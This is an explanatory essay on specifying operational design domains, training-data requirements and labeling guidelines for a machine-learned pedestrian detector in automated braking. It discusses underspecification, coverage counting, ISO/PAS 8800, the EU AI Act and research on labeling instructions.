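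The method did worse with sparse data. On an artificial domain with five parameters and 1,000 records, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly classified 86% of the outside points as inside. Setting the threshold as in step 4 worked much better. In separate tests that included this domain, it correctly excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. The method also treats headings of −179 and +179 degrees as far apart, although they differ by only two degrees.

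None of these tests involved images. The largest had twelve parameters, and in the aviation cases the system's conditions and the model's inputs were the same numbers, so the conditions didn't have to be translated into limits on the inputs. For the pedestrian detector, someone would first have to reduce an image to a few measures, such as brightness and blur, and these might not be the ones that matter.

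One objection is that the method is circular, since a domain inferred from data cannot reveal what the data lack. Christensen and colleagues largely concede this, writing that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The inferred domain includes dangerous conditions that were recorded as valid and omits good conditions that nobody recorded. They respond that the method should support experts and serve as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. Where an independent ODD exists, engineers can compare the inferred domain with it.

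This answer works better for some missing conditions than for others. If the recorded drives in the braking example contain no moderate rain, the method will exclude moderate rain, and comparing the result with the engineers' table will reveal the gap. The error is also on the safe side, as it would be with a restrictive ODD. But the comparison won't reveal a condition that is missing from both the records and the table, such as the water in the flooded underpass.

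### A domain with probabilities

The braking ODD has 81 allowed combinations but doesn't specify how often each one occurs. The detector's overall error rate depends on those frequencies. Suppose it finds 98% of pedestrians by day and 88% in low light. A tester who uses 90% daytime images will report that it finds 97% overall, while one who uses 10% will report 89%. If 60% of the pedestrians the car meets are in daylight and the rest are in low light, the correct figure is 94%.

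*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) makes this argument with pictures of cats and dogs and proposes describing the domain as a probability distribution. Engineers start with a tree of conditions, much like the one in PAS 1883. For each condition, they enter how often its values occur, using sources such as weather statistics. They also enter the dependencies between conditions, either as logical rules or as rough curves, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination.

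Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 3% of the time. If the engineers add a rule that it never snows when it is warm, all the snow must fall in the cold 40%, which leaves 35% for cold weather without snow and 60% for warm weather without snow. With more than two values per condition, many solutions can fit the given frequencies. For a dependency such as temperature rising toward midday, the algorithm picks the solution closest to the curve that describes it, and a noise setting loosens the relationship.

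Testers can then draw test cases at random from the distribution, or reweight the results of earlier tests. They can also calculate how many cases they need. For example, estimating a miss rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 9,600 cases.

This method is less open to the circularity objection because the frequencies can come from outside the dataset. Wiesbrock suggests labeling a random sample of the training data with the same conditions and testing whether its frequencies match those in the model. If 30% of driving is at night but only 5% of the training images were taken at night, the test will show the difference. However, Wiesbrock also describes how to reconstruct a distribution from labeled training data, and comparing the data with that distribution would be circular. Neither comparison can detect a condition missing from the tree.

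The evidence for the method is thin so far. Wiesbrock demonstrates it on a model of automatic train operation that includes weather, track, signals, stations and crossing roads. The model contains simplifications that would matter in practice, such as cars that don't slow down as they approach a crossing. In an earlier research project, a rudimentary version of the method supplied simulated scenes for testing a railway object detector. Wiesbrock also cites experiments on a simple example in which even rough statistical models outperformed test cases chosen by systematic combination. The next step Wiesbrock lists is a thorough trial on a concrete AI system.

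A more basic problem is that a condition's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. Random sampling produces few tests of rare conditions, and an average can hide a failure in one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate and people with light skin hardly ever, so with equal numbers of both it meets the requirement on average. To prevent this, engineers can set the limit for each group and sample tests separately for each. In the braking example, they could do this for children in the rain, but only if they had thought to treat them as a group. Ideally, they would keep dividing the conditions until the detector's failure rate is uniform within each class, which Wiesbrock admits is hardly possible with realistic resources.

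### Inside the domain but unlike the training data

Both methods compare a domain with data, but being inside the ODD is different from being like the training data, because the images the developers happened to collect may not match the conditions they decided to support.

When Dario and colleagues checked the runway detector's 12,212 synthetic training images, only 7,868, or about 64%, came from positions and orientations that the ODD allows. They removed the other 4,344 before training. If those images had stayed in the set, some views outside the ODD would have resembled the model's training data.

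For the opposite mismatch, the researchers added defocus blur and noise to test images and left the flight data unchanged. These images were unlike anything in the training set but still inside the ODD, because the aircraft was in an allowed position and the written ODD has no limit on focus. The researchers also added fog, which the written ODD excludes, but their automatic check could not detect the violation because it used only the aircraft's position and orientation.

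In the braking example, a car at 60 km/h is outside the ODD. A single image taken from it may look just like one taken at 50 km/h, and the detector may work equally well, but the car is less safe because it needs 22 m to stop on a dry road instead of 16 m. Conversely, pedestrians under large umbrellas on a gloomy afternoon are inside the ODD, but the training data may include none if the developers collected all their images in dry weather.

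A model can make an error on an image that the operational design domain (ODD) allows and that resembles its training data, and it sometimes handles an unfamiliar image correctly. Dario and colleagues therefore treat the inputs that a model gets right as a separate set, which nobody can know completely in advance. The other two sets, the inputs that the ODD allows and those that the training data covers, are easier to match. Developers can delete training images that are outside the ODD, as the researchers did. If the training data lacks conditions that the ODD allows, developers have to collect more images or reduce the ODD.

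## What a training dataset specifies and how to set requirements for it

Collecting more images changes what developers ask of a model as well as where it works. Many engineers therefore regard a training dataset as an implicit specification: whatever the examples show is what the model has to reproduce. This view follows from supervised training, in which the algorithm minimizes the average error of the model f over n examples:

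(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here yᵢ is the marked answer for image xᵢ, and L measures the error. If the people who mark the images never draw boxes around wheelchair users, the training algorithm counts every detection of a wheelchair user as an error and adjusts the model to avoid such detections. The omission has the same effect as a requirement to ignore wheelchair users, although nobody set that requirement.

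The proportion of examples from each condition also matters. Suppose 95% of the pedestrians in the training data are in daylight and 5% in low light, and the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight and 12% in low light. Cutting the daylight misses by a third would lower the overall miss rate more than eliminating every low-light miss. Training on this mix therefore gives daylight a priority that the engineers may never have intended.

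The examples in a training dataset are only a partial specification. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a model trained on limited samples may give wrong outputs for inputs it has not seen.

If every child in the training images is on a zebra crossing, the rules "detect children" and "detect children on zebra crossings" fit the data equally well. A model that has learned the narrower rule will miss a child between parked cars. A written requirement can be just as ambiguous, but a reviewer has some chance of noticing the ambiguity by reading it, which nobody can do with a million images.

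### Equal test scores, different behavior

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) showed that a training process can be underspecified in practice, meaning that it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such models by repeating the same training and changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

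Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained on the photo collection ImageNet, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger model, BiT, averaged 86.2% on ordinary photos, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 points. On photos with reduced contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Medical models behaved similarly. Copies of a classifier for eye disease scored alike on images from familiar cameras but diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

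Some of the spread in test accuracy between training runs is noise from a limited test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and found a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. But the runs that did well on one half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other half. Jordan estimated the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy at about 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 on the test set.

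Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The true standard deviation was again about 0.03 points on ordinary photos but 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, a difference Jordan could not explain. These figures are stronger evidence than the raw spreads because the correction removes the noise. They support D'Amour and colleagues' view that the training data constrain a model's average accuracy quite tightly on similar images and much less on different ones.

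The effect does not appear everywhere. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets with realistic changes in conditions, found an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6% under changed conditions and 2.0% under the original ones, after leaving out two datasets with small test groups. One possible reason is that each dataset includes training data from several sources and a validation set from another source for choosing between models. If so, varied data can specify some of the model behavior that a uniform dataset leaves unspecified.

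More recent work has found much larger differences when the training objective uses no labels. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a trained classifier to blurred images by making its predictions more confident. Five runs ended with nearly identical values of the confidence measure, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

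*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) used simulations to study how differences between runs affect comparisons of medical imaging models. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, one model had to beat another by more than 3 points for the comparison to be reliable. The 1-point figure came from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, so some of it is probably the noise that Jordan describes. By Jordan's formula for two-class problems, the accuracy of a classifier with a 10% error rate would vary by about 1.8 points on 157 cases even if every run were equally good. Sanchez and colleagues used other performance measures, but they also expect the variation to shrink on larger test sets.

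The random seed is a small part of the problem. In the ResNet-50 experiment, pixelation lowered the average model's accuracy by 56 points, so even the best seed produced a poor model. The choice of model, the training procedure and chance together determine any behavior the dataset does not specify. If the developers of the pedestrian detector retrain it on the same images, they should repeat their tests in rain and low light, because the new model may behave differently there even if its score on ordinary images is unchanged.

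### Four kinds of data requirements

Developers can reduce what is left open by writing explicit requirements for the data. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through an example. Their imaginary car drives itself in British cities by day, in variable weather, and has to stop if someone is on a pedestrian crossing. At 60 km/h it needs about 50 m to stop comfortably, so it has to identify pedestrians from that distance. From requirements like this one, the researchers derived 14 for the data, grouped under four properties:

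- **Relevance:** images show roads from a vehicle's perspective, with crossings and pedestrians of the kinds found in Britain, and come from a camera like the car's own, in a similar position.
- **Completeness:** the data include a sufficient range of environments, pedestrians, distances, degrees of occlusion (how much of a person is hidden) and sensor faults.
- **Accuracy:** every pedestrian has a correct label, and each box contains the whole person but is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.
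- **Balance:** no relevant class or feature is underrepresented compared with the others.

They then compared these requirements with JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. It had no British locations and no pelican crossings, which are British crossings with traffic lights that pedestrians operate. It also lacked people with disabilities, people carrying umbrellas and people running. It included rain and snow but no fog or sunset. Most pedestrians were very close to the car, far short of the required 50 m. No images showed the effects of a worn or faulty camera. The researchers could not establish how carefully anyone had checked the bounding boxes.

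Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that JAAD was not sufficient for their purpose, but they accepted its cameras because the resolution was compatible and the mounting position was nearly the same. This was lenient, since the cameras were consumer models and the paper warns that lenses differ in distortion. If the requirements had set a numerical limit on distortion, they would have had to examine the cameras more closely.

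The researchers also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. For unobstructed pedestrians, the miss rate was 47% at heights of 50 to 75 pixels, 20% at 75 to 100 pixels and 8% at 100 to 200 pixels. For pedestrians who were more than three quarters hidden, the rates rose to 62%, 36% and 26%.

In the braking example, the 80-pixel child at 23 m falls into a different size band from a 1.75 m adult at the same distance, who is about 126 pixels tall. The rates don't carry over directly because the cameras differ, but they are a good reason to specify height and occlusion in the data.

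The effect of weather was less predictable. With snow on the ground, the miss rate for the smallest unobstructed pedestrians was 39%, lower than the overall rate for that size. The videos came from only five locations, most of them from one, so snow may explain little of the difference.

The weakness of these requirements is the word "sufficient", which appears in all five that concern completeness. Two teams could examine the same images and disagree about whether they pass. For the braking example, the engineers could write requirements that a program or a second team can check:

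| Property | Requirement for the braking example |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows a public street in a country where the manufacturer sells the car, and comes from the production camera behind a windshield of the production type. |
| Completeness | For each of the nine combinations of lighting and rain in the ODD, the data contain at least 1,000 different pedestrians, including 200 shorter than 1.3 m, recorded on at least 20 days. |
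| Accuracy | When a second team marks 2,000 randomly chosen images, it finds that the original labels omit no more than 0.5% of the pedestrians. |
| Balance | Each lighting band contains at least 20% of all pedestrians in the data, and at least 15% of the pedestrians in each band are shorter than 1.3 m. |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the engineers would have to justify them. The completeness requirement counts people and days, not images, because ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second yields 300 nearly identical images of one child. The accuracy requirement allows a few errors, since nobody can confirm that every label in a large dataset is correct.

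Balance can also conflict with realism. If only 5% of the pedestrians in the city are children, a dataset with 15% is less representative but gives the model more examples of children to learn from. The engineers can accept that in the training data, but if the test data is skewed the same way, they would have to reweight the results or report them by group.

### Counting coverage

The completeness requirement in the table says nothing about road type, speed or occlusion. To include them, the engineers could start with the four ODD attributes and add two that describe the pedestrian: height (under 1.3 m, or taller) and occlusion (less than 25% hidden, 25 to 75%, or more than 75%). Road type has four values, and speed, lighting and rain have three each, so the number of combinations is

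4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 648

A much smaller goal is to include every pair of values, such as "night" with "under 1.3 m", in at least one image. The number of pairs is the sum, over every two attributes, of the product of their numbers of values. Taking the attributes in the order above and counting each one's pairs with those after it gives

4 × 14 + 3 × 11 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 134

Each image contains one value of every attribute and therefore 15 pairs of values. Covering every pair takes at least 12 images, because the four road types and three lighting bands alone form 12 pairs and an image can contain only one of them. Twelve images are enough if they are chosen well.

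This calculation ignores the ODD's two constraints on speed, one for shared spaces and one for moderate rain. Applying them removes 162 combinations and three pairs, leaving 486 combinations and 131 pairs. The engineers still need at least 12 images.

Twelve images are too few to measure how well the detector works. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten has a 28% chance of finding all 12 (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), and one that misses 22% of pedestrians would pass about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for a single combination is below 1%, a tester would need 299 independent images without a miss. Testing all 486 combinations this way would take about 145,000 images.

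The minimum of 12 depends only on how many values each attribute has. Testers of conventional software use such small sets because many faults appear whenever two particular settings occur together, so one test of that pair can expose the fault. One example of each pair may not be enough for a detector, which may find one child in the rain and miss another whose coat matches the wall.

Combinatorial coverage uses this kind of counting to measure a dataset. Pairwise coverage is the number of allowed pairs that occur in the data divided by the number of allowed pairs. Engineers can calculate the same ratio for groups of three values, although without the constraints there are 528 such groups and covering them takes at least 36 images. They can also compare two datasets by calculating what share of the combinations recorded in service is missing from the training data, which is useful before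 selling the car in a new city.

A training dataset can have high pairwise coverage and still have a serious gap. Suppose it contains every allowed pair except moderate rain with a pedestrian under 1.3 m. Pairwise coverage is then 130 out of 131, or 99%, but the dataset lacks 63 of the 486 allowed combinations, all of which involve children in moderate rain.

Coverage also counts one image the same as 10,000 and doesn't account for wrong labels. Like an ODD, it misses any attribute that nobody listed, such as umbrellas.

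A simpler plan is to take one basic scene and change one condition at a time. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) does this when testing a model's estimates of its own uncertainty, to avoid having too many combinations to test. In the braking example, this plan would take 13 images and cover only 75 of the 131 allowed pairs, while 12 well-chosen images could cover them all. But when the detector fails, the engineers know which change caused the failure. The same paper notes that systems in use probably meet new combinations of familiar conditions, and this plan leaves most combinations out.

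### What practitioners find difficult

Engineers in industry also struggle to say how much variety is enough. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on critical systems that use machine learning for *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023). Eight worked at five companies, including a carmaker and a telecommunications company, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges in six groups.

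Six interviewees said they had no requirements for variety or no criteria for completeness. One recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, which some companies do by undocumented habit. Three said the operating domain was unclear, which makes it hard to derive data requirements from it.

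The other half of the study concerned runtime monitors, programs that check a learned component while it operates. Five interviewees had trouble choosing what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. One asked which confidence score would ensure a correct classification. The problem also affects data collection, since a monitor that saves unusual images for retraining needs a definition of "unusual". Monitors also use scarce computing power in the car. One interviewee said that requiring a second opinion made the system reject some correct detections, and another objected that developers were moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor.

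Heyn and colleagues attribute part of this problem to trade secrets. When a supplier does not reveal how its model works, the buyer cannot relate the model's confidence to its actual performance. Without clear performance measures, the buyer also cannot determine how varied the data must be. Heyn and colleagues recommend less secrecy, a systematic process for selecting data, and safety requirements for both the model and the monitor.

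The researchers inferred these causes from the wording of the interviews and did not test them. The claim that secrecy affects data variety seems the weakest, because a developer with full access to the network would still have to decide which differences between pedestrians matter. The sample was also small, and contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview.

A related project in Sweden had similar findings with more participants. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven groups. One participant asked of pedestrian detection, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" but could not say whether to divide the cases by the size of the child in the image, the surroundings or something else. Another described working backward from results,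 with the team selecting more images of night or snow if the model does poorly in those conditions. This method is practical, but it finds gaps only in the conditions that the tests include.

From the same interviews, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues concluded in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) that the industry lacks common measures of data variation. At a workshop with 25 people from industry, data selection and data variation received the most votes among the data topics. However, only 46 votes were cast in total, and these two topics got about six and five respectively.

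### ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act

Half of the ten people in the study of training data and monitors said that the safety standards they used gave no suitable guidance for developing models. One of them pointed out that ISO 26262 sets failure rates for hardware but none for software. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

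ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like any other part of a safety-related product. Developers derive data requirements from the AI system's safety requirements, then design and collect the dataset, verify it against those requirements, validate it for its purpose and maintain it. They also analyze how defects in the data could lead to harm. The document does not set a minimum number of images or a maximum rate of label errors, so engineers would still be responsible for the figures in the braking example.

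A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard requires. It is valid for up to three years, and ISO can extend it once. By the end of 2027, ISO therefore has to extend ISO/PAS 8800, turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These criteria closely resemble the four properties in the pedestrian-crossing study, with representativeness in place of balance. The data must also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system, and JAAD would not have met this condition for a car in Britain. Developers must examine the data for bias and gaps, and their duties also cover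 how they collect and label it.

Article 10 does not yet apply. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and the resulting regulation postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months to December 2, 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that their data governance duties are unchanged. For AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, the deadline is now August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mostly provide more time and leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

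Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector. The AI Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own EU safety laws. When the European Commission writes new rules on AI under those laws, it has to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data.

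## How labeling guidelines decide what a model learns

A person labels each training image by following a labeling guideline, which is a set of written instructions on what to mark and how. *Annotation Instructions*, user documentation from the Swedish labeling company Kognic, describes these instructions as specifying what the customer wants annotated. It gives the example of a rule that boxes around cars should leave out the side mirrors. That rule is harmless for counting cars, but it would matter for a vehicle passing another in a narrow street.

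### Who counts as a pedestrian

Suppose the guideline for the braking example only asks for a box around every pedestrian. Labelers will soon come across a woman on an electric scooter, a man's reflection in a shop window, a life-size figure on a poster, and a child half hidden behind a suitcase. This guideline doesn't cover these cases, so each labeler has to decide what the car should brake for.

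Public datasets differ on such cases. *nuScenes* (2020), a driving dataset from the United States and Singapore, has labels for 23 classes of objects. For its detection challenge, the organizers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. They counted children, construction workers and police officers as pedestrians, and marked wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility" devices such as scooters as "void", which excluded them. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes for adult pedestrians, 395 for personal mobility and 2,066 for children, so children would also have been excluded if the organizers had not merged them with adults. This is reasonable for a research competition, but a carmaker that trained its detector on the ten remaining classes would adopt a decision about wheelchair users that nobody at the company had made. *Mixed Signals* (2025)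 defines pedestrians as people traveling on foot, which, taken literally, also leaves out wheelchair users.

The woman on the scooter needs a separate class. If labelers leave her out, the detector learns to ignore people like her. If they label her as a pedestrian, the software that predicts her movement will assume she moves at walking pace. The car in the braking example needs about two seconds to stop from 50 km/h. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 m/s and bicycles 4 m/s, so in two seconds a pedestrian covers less than 3 m and a scooter at bicycle speed covers 8 m. Software that brakes only for pedestrians who could reach the car's path in time would not brake for a scooter rider 6 m to the side, even though she could reach it.

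The reflection and the poster carry the opposite risk, since marking them would teach the car to brake for shop windows and advertisements.

### From a box to a braking error

The guideline also has to define where the box around the half-hidden child ends. The robotaxi company Waymo draws camera boxes around only the visible parts of objects in its public dataset. Labelers for *EuroCity Persons*, a pedestrian dataset, estimate the full extent of the body and grade how much of it is hidden. The Caltech pedestrian dataset has both kinds of box, as *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification Using Keypoint Detection and 2D Body* (2021) explains.

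The choice can cause a collision. Suppose the camera sits 1.3 m above a level road, and the software estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, assuming that the feet touch the ground there. With the camera described earlier, a point at height z and distance r appears 1,660 × (1.3 − z)/r pixels below the horizon. The child is 1.1 m tall and has stopped in the car's lane, 16 m away, behind a suitcase that hides everything below 0.55 m. The feet would be 135 pixels below the horizon, but the visible part of the child ends at 78 pixels. If the detector has learned to box only visible parts, the software calculates a distance of

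1,660 × 1.3/78 ≈ 28 m

On a dry road, the braking rule requires the car to brake when the estimated distance is 16 m or less. The estimate doesn't fall to 16 m until the child is about 9 m away. The car then travels another 4 m before the brakes take effect, and it hits the child at about 38 km/h. Estimating distance from the height of the box would be no better, because a box around half a child is as tall as a box around a whole child twice as far away.

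The labelers followed their instructions, and the detector and braking code worked as specified. Under ISO 21448, this is a specification insufficiency in the labeling guidelines, which the braking engineers may never have read.

Whole-body boxes also have a drawback, because labelers must guess where the hidden feet are, and their guesses will differ. Drawing a second box around the visible part, as in the Caltech dataset, keeps both kinds of information but takes more work.

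### Inconsistent labels, missing guidelines and contracts

People in the industry seem to worry more about such decisions than about imprecisely drawn boxes. Heyn and colleagues asked about labeling in the same seven group interviews as data variety, with participants from three carmakers, a supplier and a labeling company. At the later workshop, consistency ranked first among the labeling problems, while pixel precision received no votes. The ranking is weak evidence, since participants cast only 31 votes on labeling and consistency led by about five votes to four.

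One interviewee had seen the same type of object labeled as different classes in different images, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". A colleague said that imprecise bounding boxes were much easier to fix than inconsistent classes.

Heyn and colleagues found that companies often send out images for labeling without clear requirements. One participant who worked in data annotation said labelers don't know what to do when a guideline leaves something out. Another had no rule for whether labelers should guess at a doubtful object or mark it as unclear. Time limits make these decisions harder, because a labeler with 20 seconds per image can't think for long about how to label a scooter.

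Contracts between carmakers and suppliers add to the problem. One participant described the traditional arrangement, in which a carmaker sends a drawing to five suppliers and picks the cheapest. This does not work for learned components, because both sides keep discovering what they need and can't reopen the contract each time. One participant received requirements such as never missing a pedestrian and had to break them down into something feasible. Carmakers also press suppliers for measures of labeling quality that the suppliers struggle to define. Carmakers normally see a supplier's work only at occasional reviews, because the details are trade secrets, yet they need those details to argue that the car is safe. One participant's company had therefore chosen suppliers it could talk to over the cheapest ones.

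*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, November 2025) looks more closely at labeling guidelines. It reports on 19 interviews, totaling more than 50 hours, with 20 people from six companies and four research organizations in Europe. It identifies five challenges: rare cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One example was uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. A participant also warned that labelers interpret "visible parts" differently, so choosing the rule for the half-hidden child doesn't determine how they will apply it.

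Guidelines also change during a project. Teams add a property and send finished batches back for correction. One participant could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. Another reported that time pressure had reduced manual checks from 10% to 5%. A third said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labeling properly would have. These are individual recollections, and the researchers did not measure any of these effects.

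The participants' recommendations cover legal and ethical compliance, better guidelines, and quality checks. They suggest trying out a guideline on a few labelers, revising it where the labelers struggle, and recording which version applied to each batch. They also want labelers to know what the data is for. They want guidelines to be short yet also cover rare cases, which one participant called contradictory.

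A companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), uses the interviews to catalogue 18 error types. Six concern completeness, such as missing attributes and omitted rare cases. Five concern accuracy, including wrong classes and badly drawn boxes, and seven concern consistency, including contradictory instructions and labelers who don't know the purpose of their work. One participant complained of guidelines 140 pages long. Four industry experts reviewed the catalogue and found it useful, and one compared it to the lists of failure modes that safety engineers keep. The two papers have the same table of participants, so they are a single body of evidence. The catalogue also mixes errors an engineer can find in a label, such as a wrong class, with reasons those errors persist, such as a missing feedback loop.

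### Labeling rules as requirements

In December 2025, some of the same researchers proposed a way to write these decisions down. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, describe two documents. The carmaker, supplier and labeling company first fill in a "negotiation card" for each dataset. It has six fields:

1. the goals of the system and the model
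2. the operating conditions and the required mix of data
3. legal and ethical limits
4. tools, classes and delivery format
5. quality checks and feedback
6. who may change the guideline, and how

They then write individual rules from a template: when something occurs in a given context, the labeler shall take a given action within a given constraint. Each rule also has a reason, an acceptance test, an example picture and a link back to the card.

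The worked example happens to be emergency braking in dense cities, so it covers most of the cases above:

| In the image | Rule in the DARS example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a scooter | Pedestrian | The person is on foot |
| Person riding a scooter | Rider | Scooters are faster, so the car must brake earlier |
| Person in a wheelchair | Rider, with the extra label "wheelchair" | Slower than other riders |
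| Reflection without a physical object | Ignore | The car would brake for nothing |
| Partly hidden pedestrian | Box around the whole estimated body, including the feet | Path prediction needs the point where the feet touch the ground |

Writing the last reason beside the labeling rule would have prevented the collision with the child behind the suitcase, because an engineer who sees "visible parts only" next to "path prediction needs the feet" will notice the conflict.

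Even this short example has weaknesses. It defines a pedestrian as a live person on foot, and only the word "live" excludes posters. The rule for reflections also leaves some doubt about how to label a window that reflects a real person on the sidewalk.

The numbers in a labeling guideline need as much care as the wording. The template's sample acceptance test requires an "intersection over union" of 0.95, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The child at 23 m in the earlier example is 0.4 m across, or about 29 pixels. If a labeler makes the box one pixel too wide on each side, the score is 29/31, or 0.94, and the label fails. If a pedestrian's feet are hidden, there may be no true box to compare with.

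Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by comparing it with the 18 error types and their 44 root causes. It addresses at least one cause of every type. The card covers 29 causes and the template 18, with some overlap. From this the researchers infer that many labeling errors begin with poor agreement between the companies rather than careless work. However, DARS counts as addressing a cause if one of its documents has a place for the missing decision. For unforeseen situations, that decision is a rule about rare cases, which someone can write only after anticipating those cases. DARS has no remedy for tired labelers or missing audit logs.

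The evaluation was also done on paper, and two of its authors had helped write the catalogue. Informal feedback from industry partners was positive, but no project had used DARS for real labeling, so nobody knows yet whether it improves labels.

### Experiments with different instructions

Medical imaging offers better evidence that instructions change labels. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had 864 people outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Of these, 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 156 worked for four labeling companies. They labeled 14,040 images using one of three instructions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The researchers compared the results with high-quality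 reference outlines and counted a severe error when the overlap score was zero, for example because the labeler had missed the instrument.

Lengthening the text made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14 to 52% compared with the longer text alone. The odds of a severe error with the illustrated instructions were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. Once labelers had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well with either the short or the illustrated instructions, so the illustrated version mainly helped them recognize what to mark.

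The captions and the choice of cases may have contributed to the improvement, along with the pictures. In a follow-up study with the same three types of instruction, the illustrated version had 961 words, compared with 168 in the short text and 446 in the longer one. The pictures also showed rare cases.

That follow-up, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the labeling companies' own quality checks improved the outlines. In these checks, an experienced worker reviews every outline and corrects it where necessary. Across 57,648 outlines, the checks had little benefit. Even with the more detailed instructions, the median quality did not change at two of the four companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions had a much larger effect. The checks probably helped so little because the reviewers had the same instructions as the labelers,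 so they knew no more about what the customer wanted.

Customers nevertheless seem to neglect instructions. In a survey for the first study, 298 professional labelers named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. The researchers also looked at two years of competitions registered with MICCAI, the largest society in medical image computing, and found that 76% reported no labeling instructions.

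Surgical instruments are easier to label than pedestrians in one respect, because people largely agree on what an instrument is. The experiments therefore measured how well instructions communicate a decision already made. Research on ImageNet, the photo collection used in several of the experiments described earlier, shows how much labels depend on the question labelers have to answer.

ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of a class and showed the results to crowdworkers, who selected the images that contained an object of that class. The workers never saw the other classes. An image entered the collection if it received a "convincing majority" of the votes, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked new workers the same question about 10,000 of the images,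 but with several candidate labels for each. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten classes. Workers selected far fewer labels when asked to choose between them side by side.

Models learn the results of such labeling choices. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the one the official label named. For example, workers saw mainly a military uniform in an image labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet. Models still predicted the official labels for such images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned peculiarities of the dataset, for example that uniforms often appear in images labeled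 "pickelhaube".

### Error, ambiguity and disagreement

When two people label the same figure differently, one of them may have made a mistake. For instance, a tired labeler may overlook a scooter rider even though the guideline says to mark scooter riders. A second check or more time per image will catch many of these errors.

If the guideline does not mention scooters, two careful labelers may label them by different rules across thousands of images. Rechecking their work would not fix this, because neither has broken an instruction. Adding one sentence to the guideline would resolve the difference, but someone who knows how the car brakes should write it.

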